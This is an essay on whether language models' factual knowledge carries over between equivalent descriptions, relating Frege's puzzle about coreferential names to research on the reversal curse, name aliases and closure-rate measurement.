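# Is a language model's knowledge closed under coreferential and equivalent descriptions?

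## Frege's puzzle and what it would take for knowledge to be closed

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In the process it learns many facts, which it can recall without looking anything up. Each fact reached the model in some particular wording, but a user may ask about it in another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked Pythia-12B for the same person's occupation under two names. The model correctly answered "DJ" for David Guetta, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's.

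Knowledge is closed under a kind of redescription if anyone who knows a fact under one description also knows it under every other description of that kind. Pythia-12B's knowledge is evidently not closed under changes of name. Human knowledge is not closed in this way either, and philosophers have argued since the 1890s about what that means for belief. Much of what they worked out also applies to language models, as long as "belief" and "knowledge" refer to whatever state best predicts a model's answers. The comparison does not depend on whether models have minds.

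### Hesperus and Phosphorus

Gottlob Frege set out the puzzle in an 1892 essay. Hesperus is the brightest body in the evening sky and Phosphorus the brightest in the morning sky. Both are the planet Venus, so the two names are coreferential, meaning that they pick out the same thing. Anyone can know that Hesperus is Hesperus without observing the sky, as with any sentence of the form a = a, but it took astronomy to establish that Hesperus is Phosphorus, which has the form a = b. Frege writes that sentences of the second form "often contain very valuable extensions of our knowledge" (quoted in lecture notes from the University of Vermont), and he gives the similar example of discovering that the same sun rises every morning, not a new one. Yet if a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the thing it names, both sentences are about one planet's identity with itself, and we should learn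 no more from one than from the other.

According to *Frege's theory of sense*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, two sentences differ in cognitive significance, or what they teach, if and only if a rational agent who understands both could take some attitude to one without taking it to the other.

The puzzle also arises in reports of belief. Suppose Anna has never heard that Hesperus, seen in the evening, and Phosphorus, seen in the morning, are the same body. "Anna believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening" is true, but "Anna believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening" looks false, since she would deny that Phosphorus is visible then. Outside such reports, swapping the names doesn't change whether a sentence is true, so if Hesperus is a planet, Phosphorus is too.

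Inferring what Anna believes from what she says requires a principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out the two that philosophers use. Disquotation holds that someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Converse Disquotation holds that someone who denies the sentence, or withholds acceptance, does not believe what it expresses. Factual tests of language models rely on something like both, because they count a right answer as knowledge and a wrong one as ignorance. Converse Disquotation is much harder to defend. Some followers of Bertrand Russell, who think that the Hesperus sentence and the Phosphorus sentence express the same proposition, reject it for the more modest principle that refusing to accept a sentence shows only that there is some way of taking the proposition under which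 the person does not accept it. By that standard, the answer "actor" shows that Pythia-12B fails to produce the fact when the question uses the name "Jack Back", but not that the model lacks the fact.

The verb "believes" is something of a distraction for anyone who wants to predict behaviour. Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, separates the nature of belief from the meaning of belief reports and restates the puzzle without the reports. Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died and takes the news calmly. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and Fred, who was very fond of his eccentric neighbour Sam, is upset. But Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. If the content of a belief consists only of the people and properties it is about, then Fred already believed that Clemens had died, and we lose the obvious explanation of his change of mood, that he has just learned something.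 The same problem arises for models if we replace Fred's mood with a model's answer. Something has to explain why the model answers "DJ" when the question uses one name but not when it uses the other.

Frege explained the puzzle by saying that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The sense contains a mode of presentation, which is the way a thing is given to a thinker. Later writers also call this a guise. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) retells Frege's comparison with a telescope, in which the moon is the reference, the image in the lens is the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is a private impression. The sense is public because several people can use the same telescope, though it still shows the moon from one standpoint. Fred has two modes of presentation of one man and does not realise it. For a language model, the name or phrase in the question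 can count as the mode of presentation, without any theory of senses, since that is what an experimenter can vary.

Belief is coarse-grained if it is an attitude to a state of affairs, whatever words present it. Philosophers usually model a state of affairs as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. If identity is necessary, as is commonly assumed, Hesperus is a planet in exactly the worlds where Phosphorus is, so anyone who believes one believes the other. But mathematical truths hold in every world, so on this view a five-year-old who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 also knows that arithmetic is incomplete. Fine-grained belief can attach to a state of affairs under one mode of presentation and not under another. This fits people fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) notes that they are readier to believe in a good outcome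 when they hear of a 40% chance of getting a job than when they hear of a 60% chance of not getting it. However, a fine-grained account has to settle which changes of wording make a new belief, because if all of them do, two people who put things differently never agree. A further option divides belief into fragments, each available only in some conditions, which Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo make precise with what they call access tables.

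### Which redescriptions are cases of coreference

The failures that researchers have found in language models involve at least five ways of redescribing a fact, including swapping one name for another.

| Redescription | Example | What connects the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" | The names pick out one thing |
| A name and a contingent description | "Valentina Tereshkova" and "the first woman in space" | Both pick out one person, as history happened to go |
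| A relation and its converse | "The kitchen is above the cellar" and "The cellar is below the kitchen" | The sentences must be true or false together |
| A translation | "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" | The sentences mean the same in two languages |
| A logical equivalent | "The bridge is open" and "It is not the case that the bridge is not open" | The sentences must be true or false together |

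Coreference is a relation between expressions that pick things out, such as names and descriptions. For sentences, the useful notion is equivalence. Two ways of stating a fact are equivalent descriptions if they must be true or false together. Frege did extend reference to whole sentences, taking a sentence's reference to be its truth value. But then all true sentences corefer, and as Heck observes, anyone with one true belief and one false belief would believe everything there is to believe.

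That leaves pairs of names, and names paired with descriptions, as cases of coreference proper. Pairs of proper names are a cleaner test of belief. A person who knows where Tereshkova was born but cannot say where the first woman in space was born may simply not know who flew first. Coarse-grained belief allows for this ignorance of history, because there are possible worlds in which another woman was the first in space. Heck quotes a related example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is also his mother and the tallest woman in Greece. Heck remarks that the example is perhaps not a happy choice, since descriptions bring complications of their own.

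The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) defines the converse of a relation R as the relation that x bears to y whenever y bears R to x. For the kitchen to be above the cellar just is for the cellar to be below the kitchen, so the two descriptions are necessarily equivalent. But "above" and "below" are not two names for one relation, because the kitchen bears only the first to the cellar. Switching to the converse reverses the order of the two things without renaming either. In a question, that order determines which thing the asker supplies and which the answerer has to produce. Even when a relation is its own converse, such as being married to, a question can start from either spouse.

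A translation replaces nearly every word of a sentence, and it counts as a translation because the whole sentence keeps its meaning. It may well contain coreferential names, as in Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not. A double negation keeps all the names in the original sentence and changes only its structure.

### When a failure is a Frege case

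Recanati, in *Meaning and reference*, describes Fregean cases as ones in which a subject assents to one statement and rejects another, although the two differ only in swapping a term for a coreferential one. The example is a man who sees himself in a mirror and does not realise whom he is looking at. His failure to realise it is essential to the case. In full, then, a genuine Frege case has three conditions:

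1. The subject accepts the claim under description A.
2. The subject does not accept it under description B.
3. The subject does not accept that A is B.

Anna meets all three. So, on the day he reads the paper, does Fred.

Frege's puzzle concerns people who don't know that two names refer to the same thing. Lois Lane thinks Superman is strong and Clark Kent is weak, but she is not irrational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on belief reports, she cannot correct her mistake through reflection alone. She has to learn that the two are the same person. A colleague who agrees that Clark Kent is Superman, and still calls one strong and the other weak, already has that information and is failing to use it. The same is true of a model that makes this kind of mistake about an identity it accepts, where accepting an identity means stating, in reply to a direct question,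 that the two expressions stand for the same thing.

People also sometimes fail to use an identity they know. Braun and Saul (2002), in *Simple sentences, substitutions, and mistaken evaluations*, discuss competent speakers who know that Superman is Clark Kent. Many of them still judge, at first, that Superman leaps more tall buildings than Clark Kent, while denying that Superman leaps more tall buildings than Superman. Braun and Saul attribute this to mistakes in evaluating the sentences, not to any difference in what could make them true. Pitt reports that Saul later suggested people store the information they associate with "Superman" separately from the information they associate with "Clark Kent". If so, people who know the identity may still not consult both stores. A neural network might similarly contain both the identity and the fact but not combine them when answering a given question.

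When two statements are converses, translations or logical equivalents of each other, there is often no identity to ask about, so the question is instead whether the subject accepts that the statements are equivalent.

"Does not accept" also covers two different responses. In a gap, the model answers correctly under one description and fails to answer correctly under another, without asserting the opposite. In a contradiction, it asserts a claim under one description and denies it under another. Answering "actor" for Jack Back is a gap, since a DJ can also act, whereas answering "no" to "Is Jack Back a DJ?" would have been a contradiction. A wrong city of birth is harder to classify. Nobody is born in two cities, but only a follow-up question would show whether the model actually denies the right one. Nishida and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains an acceptable name for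 the right thing, and this kind of scoring does not distinguish gaps from contradictions.

The distinction between gaps and contradictions bears on how fine-grained belief is. When a model has a gap, a defender of coarse-grained belief can say that it believes the fact but has failed to express it. A contradiction is harder to explain this way, because it seems to require believing both a claim and its negation, and no possible world makes both true.

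### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

A model can have knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in its prompt, the text the user supplies. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using sentences about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They first fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on sentences with the name before the description. Then they gave it the description and checked which of four names it rated most likely. Accuracy was close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always gave higher probability to names that had appeared in the answer position during training. When they put all the sentences in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, accuracy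 was nearly perfect. On nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), the prompt's advantage was smaller but still noticeable.

A model's knowledge can be nearly closed over what it reads but far from closed over what it recalls, so a test of recall has to keep the relevant facts out of the prompt. Nishida and colleagues put fifteen sample questions before each test question, all about relations other than the one being tested. An experimenter who wants to know whether the model accepts that A is B should also ask in a separate conversation, because asking beforehand in the same one would put the identity in the prompt. Models that reason in writing complicate such a test because they can write down the identity themselves, for example that Jack Back is David Guetta, and then read it as they answer.

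### The closure rate and its controls

A natural measure of closure is the share of facts known under A that the model also gets right under B:

closure rate = P(correct under B given correct under A) = (number correct under both) ÷ (number correct under A)

Nishida and colleagues report their results in nearly this form. They take the title of each entity's Wikipedia article as its canonical name and split the pairs of questions by whether the model was right under that name. The split matters because a model that got every question wrong would still score perfectly on plain agreement between the two answers. The closure rate also depends on which name we start from. Pythia-12B wrongly gave baseball as the sport of José García Castro, but correctly gave soccer when the same man was called by his alias, Pepillo II. This pair is excluded from the title-to-alias rate, because the model was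 wrong under the title, and counts as a failure in the alias-to-title rate.

The raw figure needs two controls. One is to ask again under A. Some correct answers are lucky, and some models vary their answers between runs, so a model would miss a few facts the second time even with the name unchanged. Repeating the question word for word reveals little if the model is set to always give its most likely answer, so a paraphrase that keeps the name is a better check. Nishida and colleagues asked every question in a second wording, and the differences between kinds of name largely remained.

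The other control is to ask the model whether A is B. This separates possible Frege cases from failures where the model accepts the identity. Some questions should pair names of different things, because otherwise a model that always says yes will seem to accept every identity. The names should also be unambiguous. "Obama", an example in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), can mean Barack or Michelle, so an answer that is wrong about one may be right about the other.

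Here is an invented example with 100 facts.

| Question | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under A | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Under B, for facts correct under A | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Under A again, for the same facts | 76 of 80 | 95% |
| Under B, where the model accepts that A is B | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Under B, where it does not | 15 of 30 | 50% |

The 80% is ordinary accuracy, and it only determines which facts count when measuring closure from A to B. The other 20 facts don't count because the model did not show that it knew them. The model gets a quarter of the remaining 80 wrong when the description changes, so the closure rate is 75%.

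The closure rate of 75% should be compared with the 95%, which is the most one could reasonably expect of a model whose knowledge was closed. Of the 25 points missing from a perfect rate, about 5 would be missing even without the change of description, and about 20 come with it. This assumes that answers under B are no noisier than answers under A, which may well be false for rare names.

On the 50 facts where the model accepts the identity, it scores 90%, not far below the standard. It fails on five of them, and we would expect two or three failures from noise alone. Any failures that persist when the question is repeated are failures to use the identity. On the 30 facts where the model does not accept the identity, it scores 50%, and these 15 failures are the candidates for Frege cases. They make up three quarters of all the failures, although this group contains well under half of the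 facts. With only 30 facts, the 50% has a standard error of about nine points, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the gap between 50% and 90% is too large to be explained by chance.

In the 15 successes in the same group, the model gets the facts right under B without accepting that B is A. It may have learned each fact twice, once under each name, or it may have guessed correctly from the sound of the name or the form of the question. Either way, it has not carried anything over from A to B, so a high closure rate does not by itself prove that a model connects the two descriptions.

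The contrast between 90% and 50% also doesn't prove that accepting the identity produces right answers. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy correlates with how often an entity appears in the training text and with how often the particular name does. The identities a model accepts probably involve well-known things with well-known aliases, and the training text may have stated the facts many times under both names. One test is to state in the prompt that A is B and ask the 15 failed questions again. Correct answers would suggest that the model had the fact but lacked the identity, while wrong answers would mean that the missing identity was not the only problem.

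## Tom Cruise's mother: facts learned in one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported the case and named this kind of failure. A model that learns "A is B" from its training text often cannot produce A when given B. The two facts about Cruise and Pfeiffer use the same names and are equivalent, since Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother if and only if Cruise is her son. GPT-4's knowledge was therefore not closed under the change from a relation to its converse.

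### Invented celebrities and real parents

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 saw in training, so asking it about real families cannot show why it fails. Berglund and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions, paired them at random, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about these fictional people. For 30 of them the name always came first, as with Daphne Barrington, the film director whom Lampinen and colleagues later borrowed. For another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, so the model had a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

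The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then had to complete prompts whose wording it had not seen in training.

| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

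If GPT-3 had learned anything about who directed "A Journey Through Time", it should give "Daphne Barrington" a higher probability than a random name from the training set, even when it answers wrongly. Berglund and colleagues tested this in twelve runs, three for each of four model sizes, and found no significant difference in any of them. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

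Proving that a model cannot generalise is hard, because some other set-up might have worked. Berglund and colleagues tried different training settings, a different family of models (Llama) and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, but the models still failed to generalise. They also trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models got over 80% right when the instruction gave the question before the answer, and under 7% when it gave the answer first.

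For real people, they asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked about those parents, GPT-4 named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The 33% is a closure rate because the list includes only pairs where GPT-4 had named the parent. This also makes the score in the other direction 100% by construction, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

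People write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother, but rarely write about her and mention him. This is a more likely cause of GPT-4's difficulty naming the child than privacy training. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, and a celebrity's mother is often a private person, but Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

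The 33% figure comes from a 2023 model and may not apply to current ones. Berglund and colleagues point out that a large and varied training set will state many facts in both orders, which hides the problem. The problem should still be easiest to see with facts that few people write about.

### Evidence from training and from influence

Fine-tuning alters a finished model with a small dataset, so it could be a poor guide to how models first learn facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. For half of the people, the training data also included inverse questions with their answers, such as who was born on a certain date in Princeton, so the models had examples of the task.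 They still scored close to zero on inverse questions about the other half, even when the question gave all six facts and required only a first name.

Writing each biography in five ways did not help, and neither did larger models or fifty times as many people. Accuracy rose only when the biographies gave some of the facts before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

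Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, studied this without training new models. They used influence functions, which estimate how much an extra training text would change the probability of a particular answer. They made up the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much various sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell, and the rest did not change when they deleted the words about the presidency. So the reversed sentence only made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, without connecting it to the office. These estimates rely on approximations that hold near the finished model's weights, but unlike the fine-tuning experiments, they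 concern ordinary pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Why next-token training works in one direction

A model reads a text as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each a word or part of a word. Next-token training adjusts the weights to increase

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Each term is the log-probability of a token given the tokens before it. Suppose the text is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", where A is the name and B is the description.

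1. The model predicts the tokens of A from whatever came before the sentence, which may be nothing.
2. It then predicts the tokens of B with A in view. If it gives them a low probability, the update changes the weights so as to raise p(B | A).
3. No term of the sum has the model predicting A with B in view, so nothing in the update is aimed at p(A | B).

Bayes' theorem doesn't carry learning from "A is B" over to "B is A", because it relates p(A | B) to p(B | A) only within one string. It gives the probability that A came earlier in a sentence in which B came later, whereas the test puts B first and measures what the model predicts next. The two strings are connected because people tend to state a fact in both orders if they state it often. A model could in principle learn this pattern from its training text and raise the probability of "B is A" whenever it is trained on "A is B". Berglund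 and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a failure of this kind of meta-learning.

Grosse and colleagues suggest how the failure might arise inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. The lower layers process what the words already read refer to, and the upper layers settle the details of the next word. If "George Washington" comes first in a sentence, a training update mostly changes how the lower layers represent him. Answering "Who was the first President of the United States?" requires a representation of him in the upper layers. Layers do not share weights, so improving the lower representation leaves the upper one unchanged.

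Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested the role of the training objective directly. They used GLM, which can learn by next-token prediction or by blank infilling, which means predicting missing words from the text on both sides. When the missing words are the name, blank infilling trains p(A | B). On the invented celebrities, the smaller GLM trained with next-token prediction scored 69% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. With blank infilling, it scored 72% in the trained direction and 88% in reverse. The larger GLM's reverse score rose from 0% to 74%.

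### When both names are in view

The problem largely disappears if the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sentence in one order, together with three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. Three of the four model sizes got everything right, and the smallest scored 97% in one direction and 100% in the other. The model only has to find the answer in the prompt, but very small models can fail even at this. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gives GPT-2 a sentence about a father and son, then the beginning of its converse, and GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the wrong name.

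Lampinen and colleagues found the same contrast between prompt and weights in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but in one experiment the model reversed facts from its weights at a rate above chance. They had fine-tuned it on articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on the real world but with nonsense words throughout, so that "gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammals". They suggest that the model could use other facts in the articles to infer the reversed ones. For example, someone who has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can take the wings as some evidence that eagles are birds, without reversing the first statement. The scores near zero may therefore be more typical of isolated facts, such as Daphne Barrington's career, than of knowledge in general.

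Multiple-choice questions fall between recall and reading, because they show the model both terms without stating that they belong together. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and then asked for the name that matched a description. When the training sentences had put the name first, the models scored under 4% on open questions but chose the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time. When the training sentences had put the description first, the models scored 85% to 94% on open questions but only 22% to 31% on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%.

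Lin and colleagues explain both results by a tendency to start from names. When they asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact nearly always had a name as its subject. A model that learned "Daphne Barrington is the director" can recall what it knows about each person listed and pick the one that fits, without having to recall a name from a description. A model that learned "the composer is Uriah Hawthorne" can recall the name from the description, but the listed options lead it to start from the names, from which it can recall nothing. This also explains an apparent conflict with Lampinen and colleagues, whose model scored near zero with four names to choose from. They compared the probabilities of the four names without listing them in the prompt, so the model had no names to start from.

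So these models have learned something about who directed the film, but they can retrieve it only when asked in certain ways. An access table records this kind of dependence.

### Training the missing direction

If nothing trains p(A | B), an obvious remedy is to train it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. When reversed, a sentence about Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "born was Cruise". The model still predicts from left to right, but the mother's name now comes before the son's.

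The backward text has to keep names intact. If it turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", the model learns to produce the name in the wrong order for ordinary English. With names intact, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 went from 0% to 90% at producing the name from the description after learning facts with the name first. Facts learned with the description first were harder to reverse because the model had to produce a long description, and its score rose only from 4% to 6%. Cutting the text into random stretches of up to 25 tokens and reversing the order of the stretches raised the two scores to 99% and 70%.

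The gain was small on real celebrities. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with reversed text, and it named a parent's famous child 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a standard model given the same amount of computation. The method recovered full names from Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies when the question gave several facts, but accuracy stayed near zero when it gave only a birth date. The name comes after all the other facts in a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together.

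Models are good at reversing facts in their prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to expand the training data. They had a model read the training sentences and write down what followed from them, including the reversals, then fine-tuned on the enlarged set. This did about as well on the invented celebrities as putting everything in the prompt. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, also changed only the training data. Their 1-billion-parameter model reversed about half of the facts, compared with nearly none after training on the forward facts alone. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts under their recipe, which is evidence against the view that the architecture makes reversal impossible.

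### One stored fact or two

A model that answers correctly in both directions might store the fact once and retrieve it from either end, or it might store two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to determine which. They compared next-token prediction with two training methods that hide some tokens. In masked language modelling, a model that can read in both directions fills in the hidden tokens. In masked fine-tuning, an ordinary left-to-right model reads the incomplete sentence and must write out the complete one. Many facts appeared in both orders during training, but the test covered facts that had appeared only as "A, relation, B". Models trained with next-token prediction scored near zero in reverse. The table gives the results for the other two methods and for a variant in which A was never hidden.

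| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, if A is never missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two methods can be compared only in the first row, where both models started from scratch. In the other rows, masked language modelling used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and masked fine-tuning used Gemma-3, with 4 billion.

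The last column is the most informative result in the paper. In this variant, the training sentences still paired A with B, and other facts still appeared in both orders. Under masked fine-tuning, the model even had to write A, but it could always copy A from its context. This was not enough for it to answer the reverse question about a fact, because it had to be trained to predict A from B for that same fact.

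Coda-Forno and colleagues also ran a test that involved no reversal. They trained a model by masked language modelling on "A, relation, B" without hiding B, then asked it to fill in B after "A, relation". It scored 0%, although it had seen that exact sequence throughout training. These models apparently do not learn to produce anything that appears only in their input. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) tests whether training a model to reason before answering helps with reversal. It guards against a version of this problem by also training the model to output the invented names at random.

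Coda-Forno and colleagues ruled out that the successful models had learned only that A and B go together by giving them B in the wrong role. After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, a model that had stored only an association might complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", but the successful models never did.

They then looked at activity inside the models just before each answered. If the two directions shared one representation, the activity for "A, relation, B" should resemble the activity for the reverse question about the same fact. The two were far apart in both kinds of model, and in the model trained by masked language modelling, the reverse of a fact was about as far from the original as an unrelated fact was.

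Two distant representations could still be connected by a fixed rule that turns one into the other. To look for such a rule, the researchers subtracted the activity for the reversed fact from the activity for the original, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify which differences came from true reversals. In the model with masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the other model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same subject. Because the probe is linear, it can only detect differences that show up in a weighted sum of the activity, so it could have missed a more complicated rule connecting the two directions.

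The measured activity would probably differ between the forward and reverse questions even if both answers came from one store deeper in the network, because the model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that they expect the two only to be closer than unrelated facts are, and they did not find even that. Still, the collapse to 0% is better evidence for two entries than the distances are, because it does not depend on where in the network one looks. All of these results come from models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may organise their knowledge differently.

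Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, had already argued that masking and reversed text leave the two directions unconnected. They think the underlying problem is that a transformer fails to bind its representation of a person it is reading about to its representation of the same person as an answer. To test this, they trained transformers in which each person was a single symbol with its own stored vector instead of a name. These models learned to reverse facts with ordinary training, reaching a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (1 would mean that the right answer always came first). When Wang and Sun gave the people two-word names that partly overlapped with other people's names, standard transformers scored 0.0%.

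Overlapping names cause a second difficulty, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer before. One step of training changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. The first term improves a in the intended way. The second adds a change meant for b, and it grows with the overlap α·β between the two patterns. So what the model learns about one Smith leaks into what it stores about another. Wang and Sun got around both difficulties with a design that makes its predictions about people instead of words, and that gives each name a separate place in memory. They admit that the separate places would get in the way if one person had two names.

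### Whether this is a Frege case

Like Anna with Hesperus and Phosphorus, GPT-4 gets a fact right in one form and not in another. But Anna doesn't know that her two names refer to one planet, whereas the names in the Cruise case stay the same, so there is no hidden identity to discover. GPT-4 also seems to treat the two forms as equivalent, since it can infer one from the other whenever the first is in its prompt. It resembles the colleague who agrees that Clark Kent is Superman but doesn't use that fact.

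The statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", more closely resemble Frege's own examples because they have the form a = b. But Frege's puzzle is about the difference between a = b and a = a, while the reversal curse is about the difference between a = b and b = a. Under the test in the Notre Dame lecture notes, a = b and b = a would differ in what someone can learn from them only if a person could rationally accept that Hesperus is Phosphorus while doubting that Phosphorus is Hesperus, and it is hard to see how anyone could. So modes of presentation in Frege's sense would not explain the failure. An explanation of that kind would need modes of presentation fine enough to include word order.

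A question about Cruise's mother and one about Pfeiffer's son differ in both word order and relation, but these are separate matters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B in a sentence does not always give its converse. For example, "white is snow" does not restate "snow is white". Using the converse also does not always reverse the direction of recall. *DiffER* (2026) compares the questions "Who is A's parent?" and "Whose child is A?", which both supply A and ask for B. A diffusion language model, which fills in a text in stages and not strictly from left to right, had near-perfect recall with the trained wording but did significantly worse with the other, so its problem was at least partly with the relation. GPT-3 was tested with the same relation, "is", in both directions, and reversing the direction of recall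 was enough to make it fail completely.

Most of these failures are gaps rather than contradictions. If GPT-4 cannot name Pfeiffer's son, or names someone else, it has not denied that Cruise is her son. A contradiction would require the model to answer no when asked whether he is. But that question mentions Cruise, and the multiple-choice results suggest that a model could then recall his mother in the usual direction and answer correctly.

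Models that learned the description first are an exception. Lin and colleagues show a Llama-2 model choosing Xavier Pendleton from a list, on the grounds that he composed "Abyssal Melodies". The model scored 91% on open questions of this kind, so without the list it would most likely have named Uriah Hawthorne. Only one person can be *the* composer, so the model comes close to asserting a claim in one setting and denying it in another.

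### Order effects in human recall

People also remember some things better in one direction. Berglund and colleagues note that reciting the alphabet is slower backwards, and they cite psychological research in which people find it harder to recall a list in reverse. Li and Lewandowsky (1995) changed the visual and spatial features of the material, which affected backward recall but not forward recall. Psychologists have taken this as a sign that forward and backward recall depend on different mechanisms, which is broadly similar to Coda-Forno and colleagues' picture of two entries. Other primates also often fail to transfer what they have learned in one temporal order to the other.

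These experiments mostly concern lists, where the order is part of what people must learn. Nobody who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space seems to have to guess when asked who the first woman in space was. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human order effect as stark as the one in their models, which did no better than chance. But the psychology studies they cite did not test people on the same task, so the size of the difference between people and models is unknown.

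The closest human parallel is probably reciting a text learned by heart. Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the American anthem comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". It gave the wrong line, although it could produce the "O say" line when given the one before it. Many people would have to recite from an earlier line to find the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li saw GPT-4 use a similar method to find the preceding verse in the Bible. It wrote down the current verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number.

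## Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento: other names for the same person

Using a different name for the subject of a question changes only how the question refers to the subject. The relation and the answer stay the same, whereas reversing a fact keeps both names but changes which one the model has to produce. For example, "What is Pelé's occupation?" and "What is Edson Arantes do Nascimento's occupation?" have the same answer because they are about the same footballer. Of all the redescriptions researchers have tried on language models, changing the subject's name is the closest to Frege's Hesperus and Phosphorus.

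### Aliases from Wikipedia

A large test needs thousands of pairs of names for the same thing. Nishida and colleagues, who found that Pythia-12B knew David Guetta's occupation but not Jack Back's, took their pairs from Wikipedia. Editors there create redirects, such as the one that takes a reader from "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". They also label many redirects by kind, in this case as an initialism.

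Not every redirect is another name for the same thing. The title of a book may redirect to its author, for example. Nishida and colleagues went through the common labels by hand and kept 33 that mark a real variation in the name. They sorted these into three types:

- alternative names and abbreviations, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder
- spelling variants, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy
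- typical errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo

They then attached the names to facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, using 16 relations such as occupation. The dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs, each matching a canonical name (the Wikipedia article's title) with an alias. Each question comes in two wordings, one from an older benchmark and a GPT-4o paraphrase of it.

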